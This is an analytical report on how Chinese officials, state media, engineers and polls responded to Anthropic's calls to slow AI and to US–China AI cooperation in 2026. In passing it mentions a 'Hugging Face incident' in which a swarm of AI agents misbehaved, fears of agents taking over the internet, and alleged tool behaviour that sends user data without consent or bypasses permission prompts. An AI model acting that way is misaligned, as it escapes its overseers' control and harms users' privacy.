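On 12 September Amodei published another essay, which called for slower AI development. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted the essay's claim that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". This time Chinese readers could hardly miss the passages on China, and many of the engineers who had followed Anthropic's work most closely were furious. The January and September essays aren't a clean comparison, because the later one also proposed measures to restrict China's AI, but January's coverage would still have been a very poor guide to September's reaction.

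Despite the anger, Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) found in November that Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but not outright opposed to it, much like their American counterparts.

### From commentary to regulation

Duff suggests that contributors to AI Era and Synced may influence policymakers and key employees at Chinese AI companies, for instance by persuading them that AGI could come soon and be hard to control. He bases this on Sheehan's research into how China makes its AI rules.

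*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. First, a real-world change, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology then determine how people may understand the problem. In the third layer, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue about solutions. Finally, Party and government bodies turn some of those ideas into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers, and an idea from the third layer is unlikely to get far if it contradicts Xi's stated wishes. Within those limits, Sheehan found the debate on AI unusually lively, because the subject was new and technical and few ministries had entrenched interests in it.

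*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows two early sets of rules back to their origins. It reports that almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The first, in Science and Technology Daily in August 2018, described a Pentagon project to detect fake videos. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from an old television drama, and the clip went viral. Two months later a legislative subcommittee proposed adding a ban on such fakes to China's civil code.

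Foreign influence is harder to establish for the algorithm registry, a database in which companies must file details of certain algorithms. When the internet regulator consulted experts about the registry, one pointed to New York City's similar directory of algorithms used by city agencies. But Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar, had called for a registry as early as 2016, and China already required people to register many other things, including construction projects and the colour of their cars.

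The clearest example of writing that changed a rule came mostly from within China. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of food delivery apps whose algorithms set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them. The public was outraged, and within about a year the regulator had included protections for these workers in its rules on recommendation algorithms. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article prompted the protections. The reporters had relied on Chinese sociologists, who built on American work about algorithms and culture.

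These examples show that the route exists, and in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026), Sheehan again described Chinese policy experts as willing to adapt American ideas. But none of the examples involves catastrophe. Regulators acted on deepfakes and delivery apps because the Party already worried about online content or because the public was angry, and the essays on superintelligence have provoked no comparable outcry. Duff doesn't identify any official or regulation that drew on one of the four essays, so his suggestion about AI Era and Synced is still a plausible guess.

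### Hinton, Bengio and their Chinese co-authors

Warnings by Western scientists have reached China more directly, and their route is better documented. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have written and signed prominent warnings of catastrophe with Chinese colleagues. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with them in October 2023. It warned that unchecked AI could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao then signed a joint statement at the first of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement from the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, recommended red lines that AI development should not cross, and the head of Zhipu, a leading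 Chinese AI company, signed it too. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

Senior academics have more say in policy in China than in the United States because they sit on the government's advisory bodies. Xue chaired the committee whose 2021 ethics document said that AI should always be under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the idea in October 2023. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight of AI safety in a major policy document, in a passage that also covered biosafety and disaster prevention. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, although they didn't define those threats.

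The 2025 safety framework is more specific. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that it recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and warns that terrorists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Experts from research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it brought existential risks into policy considerations. But the framework isn't binding, unlike China's rules on political content, and it covers nearly thirty risks.

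This sequence fits the idea that scientists brought the warnings to the government, but officials had other reasons to adopt the language. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the government's support for the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, cautions against assuming that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging, and argues that they differ fundamentally.

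Some Western vocabulary has entered Chinese discussion of AI risk. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on how an AI that improves itself could set off an "intelligence explosion", an idea that Western researchers had debated for years. The paper argued that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Gao has also lectured the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI, and in 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility. The phrase "intelligence explosion" appeared in *Qiushi* in 2026, although nobody has traced how it got there.

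There is much less evidence of what the wider public thinks of Hinton and Bengio. Some Zhihu users who discussed "AI 2027" referred to Hinton's work. In April 2026 several Chinese sites carried a commentary on a panel that US Senator Bernie Sanders held with Xue and Yi Zeng. The commentary stressed Sanders's fear of human extinction and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. Unlike Amodei's essays, warnings that Chinese scientists have helped to write or present are unlikely to describe the Chinese government as the enemy, so a cautious translator has little to cut.

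## The suspicion that AI safety is a way to contain China

The anger at Amodei in September 2026 had been building for twenty months. Behind it is a suspicion that turns up in state media, in engineers' WeChat groups and on Zhihu, that Americans who talk about AI safety mainly want to hold China back. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Prominent Americans who want to slow AI down also want export controls on China.
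2. A slowdown on those terms preserves the American lead.
3. The people who propose it profit from that lead.
4. So their talk of safety is a pretext.

Few Chinese writers go through all four steps, and some accept the first three without the last. Their usual example is the American company Anthropic, so the history of the suspicion is largely a history of Chinese reactions to that company.

### Chinese reactions to Anthropic before September 2026

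Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei wrote in an essay titled "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". ChinaTalk quoted the line when it interviewed him soon afterwards.

The first Chinese reactions were fairly mild. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* describes discussions in WeChat groups of leading engineers, product managers and investors. Many thought that Amodei's view "isn't entirely wrong", but that he had left out important facts and sounded small-minded. One wrote that the heads of American AI companies had stopped caring about technology and were picking political sides. Another told Amodei that blowing out someone else's candle would not make his own shine brighter, which is very close to a line Xi Jinping used in a 2023 speech.

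One engineer's rebuttal won a lot of praise and shares. He conceded that export controls would delay some Chinese breakthroughs, and he didn't treat DeepSeek's success as a miracle, since any team with enough money and skill could have followed the same path. But he argued that AI resembles energy or cloud computing more than nuclear weapons, so no country can keep it from spreading. He criticized Amodei for misjudging what the controls could achieve, not for dishonesty.

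The accusation of dishonesty appeared within weeks. In the February interview, Amodei rated DeepSeek the worst on safety and said he would welcome its researchers to the United States. He said he was concerned about authoritarian government and had no animus against China as a country. According to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, several Chinese accounts translated the interview in full. One translation that included the remarks on authoritarianism disappeared from WeChat, while others stayed up. A WeChat account called AI趋势全天候 commented that nobody would deny the importance of AI safety, but people should beware of those using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another account complained of double standards.

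An investment blogger argued that Amodei thinks containing China matters more than safety itself, because only a country with a large lead has time to make its technology safe. This interpretation is closer to Amodei's actual reasoning than the shield theory is, since it treats the lead as a means to safety. The blogger added that such reasoning implicitly makes China responsible for the risks Americans take when they hurry.

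In September 2025 Anthropic, an American company, stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, even those based outside China. Until then the dispute had mostly been about what the US government should do.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its models through "distillation", which means training one model on the answers of another. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found that Chinese critics repeatedly used the phrase *zei han zhuo zei* (贼喊捉贼), "the thief crying thief". They argued that Anthropic had itself trained on data scraped from the internet without permission and was now presenting its rivals' copying as a foreign attack. The technology outlet 36Kr called the accusation a lobbying document because Anthropic published it during contract negotiations with the Pentagon.

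Guanxin, a column on the news site Guancha, commented on Anthropic's claim that it could trace suspicious queries to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories. The column argued that this showed how a company selling a closed model can watch and punish its users in the name of security, which it saw as a strong argument for open models. ChinaTalk found this presumptuous, since a company that sells access to an open-weight model through its own servers can also see its customers' queries. Users can avoid that only by running the model on their own machines.

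The mistrust then reached the official press. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a policy paper on two possible futures for 2028. In the one it preferred, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and dominates AI rule-making. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". The same newspaper later published a long and sober account of the Hugging Face incident.

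On 4 June Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and called on the world's major laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that days earlier Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

### The "American disease"

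玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary channel linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published the most elaborate version of the case on 30 August in *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic has caught the American disease"). The channel begins with Amodei's promise that good AI could make the world "stunningly beautiful", and asks how a company so sure it was saving humanity came to stand for surveillance and hegemony.

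The writer's first evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In July China's industry ministry said the tool contained a backdoor that sent users' locations and identifiers to remote servers without their consent. The writer found more evidence in developers' complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub. In January one developer had noticed Claude Code contacting a website every few seconds, and got no substantive answer when he asked why. The tool also has a setting that skips requests for the user's permission. This is a weak example, since users have to switch it on and its name begins with "dangerously". A newer mode, in which the software itself determines which actions are safe, is a stronger example because it became the default on 14 August.

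The writer then turns to world politics, arguing that a company whose software decides for its users also wants to decide for other countries. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it gave $40 million to a group concerned with regulating AI risk. Meanwhile, the American government weakened its plan to check new models before release, cutting the period for official access from 90 days to 30 and keeping it voluntary. Anthropic is therefore both subject to the rules and one of those deciding which models count as dangerous. A programming tool's settings are weak evidence that a company wants to decide for other countries, but the point about Anthropic's two roles doesn't depend on them.

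The writer says Anthropic "truly believes" that it is right and that its own safety standards are the world's, and treats this lack of self-doubt as the greatest danger. The writer never calls the company's concern for safety a pretence.

The piece does not reject limits on AI, and it ends with two conditions for talks with Washington. The first is that both countries separate real threats from commercial competition, using a definition that neither imposes on the other. They could then jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause severe harm, and leave ordinary research and business alone. The second is that Washington apply its rules to American companies first, by investigating Anthropic's data collection, publishing the results and accepting third-party audits. The text would suit an official who wanted to prepare readers for hard bargaining over AI.

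### September 2026

Two weeks later, on 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he feared could outpace people's ability to control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's had might be able to take over the entire internet.

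His plan had three steps, which could overlap. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He wrote that controlling the pace worldwide would require cooperation with China. Radio France Internationale reported that he proposed talks like the Cold War strategic arms limitation talks.

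He also wanted to hold China back in the meantime. He argued that Washington should sell it no powerful chips or chip-making equipment, crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and stop Chinese companies from distilling or stealing American models. If the United States did this well, he expected this to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Global Times quoted that passage and counted his twelve mentions of China.

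Two ministries replied to the essay, the commerce ministry more harshly than the foreign ministry. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about the essay on Monday, said all parties should work together on AI. He added that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The commerce ministry, which handles the trade war over chips, called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", in remarks carried by Global Times. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry was treating one executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. Trump had dismissed the idea of a slowdown on Sunday, on the grounds that "whoever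 wins AI, wins".

The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from a short Global Times commentary on Sunday. The newspaper told Chinese readers that Amodei wanted to strangle China's AI and widen the gap before negotiating, on conditions, about slowing down together. That description is hostile but close to the plan he published. The commentary omits Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, the only one it made regardless of what others did. In an English version carried by The Straits Times, Global Times accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", which is hard to reconcile with his call for talks.

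The commentary spread widely under other names. 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) (roughly, "Taking aim at China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script") ran on the official account of Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Party committee. It credits Global Times at the bottom, so a count of hostile headlines from that weekend would include the same few paragraphs more than once.

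On Monday Global Times also published a longer report citing three experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for both China's cooperation and measures to slow China down. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who co-wrote the CISS poll, pointed to Anthropic's growing competition from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics programme at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is. He argued that a company whose product will supposedly decide the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure" and is valued accordingly.

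Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who worried about the censors, wrote the angriest post of the weekend on 13 September. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips calculate quickly, and expected AI to match him at it within six months to a year. He said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because rivals would make him obsolete anyway if he slowed down. He saw two possible futures, communism or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies own the best technology and everyone else gets the leftovers. He wrote that Anthropic in permanent control of the best AI would be as grave as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He had joined DeepSeek and stayed because it gives its models away.

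Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but suspects that Liu considered it a fair response to what Amodei had said about China's political system. The post went viral. The technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned financial outlet Yicai all covered it sympathetically, and five days later the post was still online. DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to take it down.

Zhang found overwhelming support for the post, both in its comments and on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu. Commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human", praised DeepSeek for sharing its work with everyone, and dismissed Amodei's talk of great dangers as tired alarmism. These people chose to comment on a DeepSeek employee's essay, on platforms where abusing an American company carries no risk, so their numbers are weak evidence of what Chinese engineers in general think. Still, their language is very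 different from the remark about the candle. In Zhang's account, Chinese technologists had grown up believing that they and their American colleagues shared the same dreams and business sense, and were furious to find that some of those colleagues saw themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

The theme lasted into late November, when the portal NetEase (网易) carried *深扒Anthropic如何把“造福全人类”做成华盛顿生意* ("Digging into how Anthropic turned 'benefiting all humanity' into a Washington business", 2026).

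### Would a slowdown keep China behind?

The argument's first step is right that many Americans who want to slow AI down, including Amodei, also want to hold China back. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists proposals from an American report on AI that does AI research. One is to extend the lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks", and the next is diplomacy to manage the same risks.

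The argument for linking safety to export controls is that a company with a two-year lead over its rivals, unlike one with a two-week lead, can spend six months testing a model and still be first. Someone sincerely concerned about safety might therefore recommend export controls, and so would someone who only wants to beat China. A Chinese reader can't tell from the recommendation which motive is behind it.

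Other American proposals start with joint work. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to use the September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom runs a company in the race, have co-written their warnings with Chinese scientists. The first step applies much better to company heads and Washington strategists than to academics.

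Whether a slowdown keeps China behind depends on who slows down and by how much. Suppose that the best American model is ahead of the best Chinese one by eight months of progress at full speed. Sixteen months later, the lead could look like this:

| What happens | American speed | Chinese speed | American lead, in months of full-speed progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans slow down alone | Half | Full | 0 |
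| Both countries slow down equally | Half | Half | 8 |
| Americans slow down and export controls slow China more | Half | A quarter | 12 |

American hawks fear that the United States will slow down alone. That fear explains titles like Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) and Trump's claim, reported in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), that regulating AI could let China overtake. Some readers thus saw the same essay as a plot against China, while others saw it as a gift to China. Amodei's export controls are his answer to the second group. Without them, American companies that slowed down first would give up their lead while they waited for Beijing to do the same.

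From Beijing, the same controls look like a concession China has to make before anyone has offered it a deal. An equal slowdown would also favor the United States. If both countries slowed to half speed, China would still be eight months of progress behind, but it would need sixteen months to reach the point where the Americans started. Some American writers say openly that the lead would survive. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues this and calls for a serious effort by Washington to secure Chinese restraint in return. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts that Beijing will not sign anything that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual agreement.

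So the Chinese critics are right about the plans now on offer, but they would be wrong about some other kinds of limit. A limit on how fast both countries advance would keep China behind, whereas a cap on capabilities would let it catch up. If both countries agreed that no company may build a system that can design a pathogen or break into a power grid unaided, Chinese laboratories could keep improving until they reached the same cap as the Americans. Joint limits on truly dangerous capabilities, which Yuyuan Tantian accepted in August, are much closer to this kind of cap.

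### Profit and sincerity

Anthropic gains from being ahead, and its interest goes beyond chips. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, examines a policy essay that Amodei published in June. He proposed mandatory testing by outside experts for every model above a certain amount of computing power. Anthropic already pays for such tests, so the rule would cost it little, but it would be a heavy burden for start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Yao and Guo also noticed that he wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use. That limit is strange for someone worried about humanity as a whole, and they took it as a gesture towards the Trump administration. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in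 AI".

Still, Anthropic's principles have sometimes cost it money. On the day it accused the three Chinese laboratories, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was demanding that it remove its model's safeguards to allow unrestricted military use. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump barred the company from federal contracts, and Hegseth said he would label it a supply chain risk, as Washington had done with Huawei. Chinese netizens enjoyed the irony. But if Anthropic used safety only as a cover for American power, it would have had good reason to accept Hegseth's demand.

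Yao and Guo also cite the events of 12 June. A day after Amodei's essay called for closer coordination among democracies, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, despite the company's closeness to Washington. Anthropic couldn't easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

None of this shows what Amodei really thinks, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain. When a drug company's salesman tells Ms Lin, the invented pharmacist, that a competitor's pill damages the liver, she knows his motive but also that he may be right, so she looks up the trials. For AI, the nearest thing to a trial so far is the Hugging Face incident, and she can read METR and Redwood's investigation of it in Chinese. OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent an accident that embarrassed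 it. In 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei also co-wrote a research paper on how AI systems could cause accidents, so his worry is older than his company.

Some Chinese writers have also resisted the pretext theory. During the Pentagon dispute in early 2026, another Guancha column, Xinzhi Observatory (心智观察所), argued that Anthropic was being consistent. It said Amodei thinks highly capable AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, so he both criticises Chinese companies for copying his models and refuses to give the American military unrestricted use of them. The column acknowledged that Anthropic had taken part in America's story of technological competition with China, but said its original concern was "capability proliferation" rather than "hostility toward any particular nation". A later essay called a Chinese lead a "grave danger", so the column's account needs a correction.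 Amodei thinks powerful AI is dangerous everywhere and more dangerous under an authoritarian government.

Yao and Guo take a middle position, writing that safety claims and commercial interests are "not necessarily in opposition" and can reinforce each other. Weijin Research, an independent Chinese firm, had similarly described Anthropic's safety-first principle as both a moral standard and a commercial moat.

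Habit is part of the reason these readings haven't prevailed. Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing read the same American blogs and papers as their colleagues in Washington, but explain them with balance sheets and polls and look for a coordinated plan against China. They tend to miss how strongly some Americans believe what they say, and how bitterly those Americans quarrel among themselves.

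Whether AI safety advocates are sincere matters less than the intensity of the argument suggests. Export controls hurt Chinese chip buyers just as much when the people recommending them are honest. Yuyuan Tantian could accept that Anthropic believed in its mission and still reject the company's terms.

### Distrust, disbelief and refusal

The September critics disagreed about how dangerous AI is, and those with official backing were often the least dismissive of the danger.

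| Who | On Amodei or Anthropic | On danger from AI | On working with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry spokesman | "Fearmongering" | Not addressed | In favour |
| Global Times commentary | A "Cold War playbook" | Loss of control is a real problem for all humanity | In favour of shared governance that includes China |
| Yuyuan Tantian | Sincere and domineering | Some capabilities could do severe harm | In favour of joint testing and limits, on conditions |
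| Liu Shaoshan | Gains from exaggerating the danger | Long-term risks deserve serious attention | No stated view |
| Liu Shengyu | Must never control the best AI | Fears a few companies owning superhuman AI | No stated view |
| Some commenters on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu | "Techno-fascist" | An alarmist dead horse | No stated view |

Global Times argued that shutting out China, one of the largest suppliers of AI, would increase the danger of losing control of the technology. This argument is convenient for Beijing, but it also commits the newspaper to the view that the danger exists. Officials in Beijing and elsewhere had been making the case for US–China talks on AI all year. On the Tuesday after the essay, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. Nine days later, despite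 the uproar over Amodei, the two governments announced that they had agreed to a standing dialogue.

Distrust seems to have done more damage among the engineers. Commenters who call Amodei's warnings a dead horse have gone from disliking him to dismissing what he says, and some of them may work on the systems he is warning about. Liu Shengyu, however, expects superhuman AI soon and describes a race that no single participant can leave, which is almost exactly the problem that advocates of an agreed slowdown say they want to solve. An agreement between the two countries is one way out of such a race, but Liu didn't mention it and put his hopes in giving the best models to everyone.

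Even if everybody trusted each other's motives, Liu and Amodei could still disagree about whether the strongest models should be open. Someone who fears that a few companies will own superhuman AI wants them to be open, while someone who fears loss of control objects that nobody can recall an open-weight model.

In August Yuyuan Tantian demanded that American companies accept third-party audits, and in September Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators such as METR. On this point the two sides were closer than either acknowledged, though their positions did not fully match. METR is American and would look at safety practices and training, while the Chinese complaint was about the data that Claude Code sends back to the company. An offer to let Chinese experts see the evaluators' findings would have tested how much of the suspicion was about Anthropic's secrecy and how much was about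 its nationality.

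## Cooperation with the United States as the role of a responsible power

Four days after the foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, Global Times told its English readers in *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) that working with the United States on AI was "never a choice, but an imperative". Officials see no contradiction in this because they blame containment on "some in the United States" and describe managing a dangerous technology as the job of large countries in general.

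### What the phrase means for AI

"Responsible major power" translates *fuzeren daguo* (负责任大国). *Daguo* literally means "big country", and Chinese translators switch between "major country" and "major power". The phrase became common in the late 1990s, after Beijing won praise for keeping the yuan steady during the Asian financial crisis even though a cheaper currency would have helped Chinese exporters. On AI, by contrast, Chinese officials mostly propose joint limits and shared duties, and rarely name anything that China would give up on its own.

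"Responsible" can describe China alone or the two leading AI countries together. Global Times calls China "a responsible AI player" and cites the country's safety framework as proof. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel who is now a researcher at CISS, said that China and the United States, as leaders in the field, had a responsibility to discuss the risks and to develop common rules if they could. He thus gave Washington a share of the responsibility and ranked the two countries as equals.

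Xi Jinping applied the idea to AI in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Beijing declares in the initiative that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop AI. It also opposes exclusive technology blocs and supports talks within the United Nations on an international AI body.

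Xi went further in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, at the opening of China's annual World AI Conference. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" but "a symphony of international ..." (Global Times, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, 2026). According to the Chinese text in People's Daily (2026), he began by asking, among other questions, how people should live with machines that have begun to think and how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions. One of the speech's four parts dealt with AI *anquan*. He asked countries to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep AI under human control at all times.

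He also warned against any country stretching the concept of national security to put its own interests above everyone else's. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) calls this "a clear dig at the US". The British think tank sees the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched at the conference, as an attempt to counterbalance American influence over AI rules. Global Times describes WAICO as the first intergovernmental organisation set up to deal with AI's opportunities and challenges, and both descriptions can be right. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them in the Global South. Governments that want cheap AI and a say in its rules are an important audience for the responsible-power message, and China can impress them without reaching any agreement with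 Washington.

### In English and in Chinese

Much of the warmest material on cooperation is in English, so it shows what Beijing wants foreigners to think. The most authoritative text, however, appeared in both Chinese and English. People's Daily printed the Chinese commentary on 1 June 2026 under Zhong Sheng, a pen name it uses for its views on foreign policy, and the English version, *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), followed three days later. In the South China Morning Post article *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*, Tian (2026) called the commentary one of Beijing's clearest statements of how AI fits into relations with Washington.

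Zhong Sheng wrote that the two countries should compete fairly "while upholding major-power responsibilities through cooperation", and that the world did not want an "AI iron curtain". Much of the piece is about business. Zhong Sheng praises a joint project by Lenovo and Nvidia, and reports that a Fox News host ordered grilled sausages from a robotic kiosk in Beijing. Zhong Sheng mentions "risks and challenges" without naming any. The piece presents cooperation as profitable and American curbs on chips, investment and cloud computing as obstacles to it, but doesn't explain what might go wrong with AI if the two countries failed to cooperate.

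The Global Times column of 18 September opens with a poll at a Yale event for chief executives, in which 93% considered AI safety threats real, and argues that no country can deal with such threats alone. It recommends bringing the two largest AI powers under "one common safety framework", but concedes that cooperation is "no panacea". It also accuses leading American companies of using talk of risk to keep competitors out, and people in Washington of using it to justify chip controls. The column was in English, however, and the newspaper's Chinese readers had spent that week reading its attack on Amodei.

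Other pieces for foreigners combine the two messages less smoothly. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) asks major countries in its subtitle to "shoulder their responsibility", but begins with a long complaint about the "China AI threat" narrative, including an American group's campaign to pay social media influencers to praise American AI and disparage China's. In August, Fu Suixin argued in China Daily's *Shared responsibilities* (2026) that AI security was the most realistic area for cooperation because the greatest common risk was AI systems behaving unpredictably, not one country taking the lead. Fu's example was the Chinese model that helped Hugging Face, although the model played a smaller part in the rescue than the article implies.

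Similar arguments appear in Chinese. On 24 October Economic Daily, a state newspaper, published Wan Zhe's *共同做大全球人工智能产业* (2026; roughly, "Growing the global AI industry together"). The Communist Party's news site reposted it on its theory pages. Wan, a researcher at Beijing Normal University, wrote that relations between the two countries on AI now bear on "the common destiny of humanity" and are no longer a purely technical matter. Wan's list of new risks included deepfakes, biased algorithms and systems that go out of control. In July Huan Yu Ping (2026), another People's Daily byline, had called for an end to zero-sum thinking and for a fair global system of AI governance.

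| Who | When in 2026 | Language | Dangers named | Request to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Daily (Zhong Sheng) | 1 and 4 June | Chinese, then English | None in particular | Drop curbs on chips, investment and cloud computing |
| Global Times | 18 September | English | None in particular | Stop using AI risk to justify chip controls |
| Sun Chenghao in China Daily | 24 September | English | Cyberattacks, biological risks, losing control of AI agents | None of Washington alone |
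| Wan | 24 October | Chinese | Deepfakes, biased algorithms, systems out of control | End the technology blockade |

The Chinese-language pieces are no harsher than the English ones, and Wan is more specific about danger than Zhong Sheng, so the responsible-power message is meant for domestic readers as well as foreign ones. It may not reach many people at home, though, since the theory pages of a Party website probably have far fewer readers than Weibo's trending list.

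Translators sometimes change the emphasis. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), published in the American magazine Foreign Policy shortly before the September talks, Xiao Qian of CISS described growing mistrust between the two governments. CISS's Chinese headline for the article, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), means that the two countries should advance AI *anquan* together, and omits the distrust. Where Xiao's English has "AI safety and security", the Chinese has only *anquan*. CISS posted the English original underneath, but a Chinese reader who saw only the headline would get a more harmonious picture.

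### Polls on the United States and on cooperation

There is no national poll on AI cooperation with Washington, so the nearest evidence is three polls about the United States in general and one question that pollsters asked elite students.

In the 2025 CISS survey, 78.8% of respondents agreed that American strategy was to contain China's development and rise. Only 13% thought Washington wanted healthy competition, and 15% thought it wanted to cooperate for common prosperity; respondents could apparently choose more than one answer. They saw some room for cooperation, but not a great deal. They rated economic and trade cooperation highest, at 3.31 on a five-point scale, followed by people-to-people exchange, international security and technological innovation, with climate change and public health lower still. AI safety was not on the list, but it could fall under either security or technology,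 both in the middle of the ranking.

Zeller and colleagues found that 73% of respondents in the China Pulse poll agreed that the United States threatened China's national security, up from 61% in a smaller pilot that summer. Yet 75% saw common interests with the United States in economics and trade, 71% in global security and 68% in technological innovation.

In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report on a telephone poll that had finished several months earlier. In that poll, 17% of respondents called the United States a friend of China and 83% did not. Asked how China should deal with the United States, 61% chose a mixture of friendly cooperation and limiting American power, depending on the occasion, while 23% preferred friendly cooperation and 15% actively limiting American power.

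These percentages give a minimum for how many people both distrust the United States and want to work with it. In China Pulse, 73% saw the United States as a threat, and 29% did not see a common interest in global security. Even if all of that 29% were among the 73%, 44% would still have seen both a threat and a common interest.

| Poll | Distrust | Openness to cooperation | Smallest possible share giving both answers |
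|---|---|---|---|
| Zeller and colleagues | 73%: a threat to national security | 71%: common interests in global security | 44% |
| Zeller and colleagues | 73%: a threat to national security | 68%: common interests in technological innovation | 41% |
| Kafura and colleagues | 83%: not a friend | 84%: friendly cooperation, always or when appropriate | 67% |

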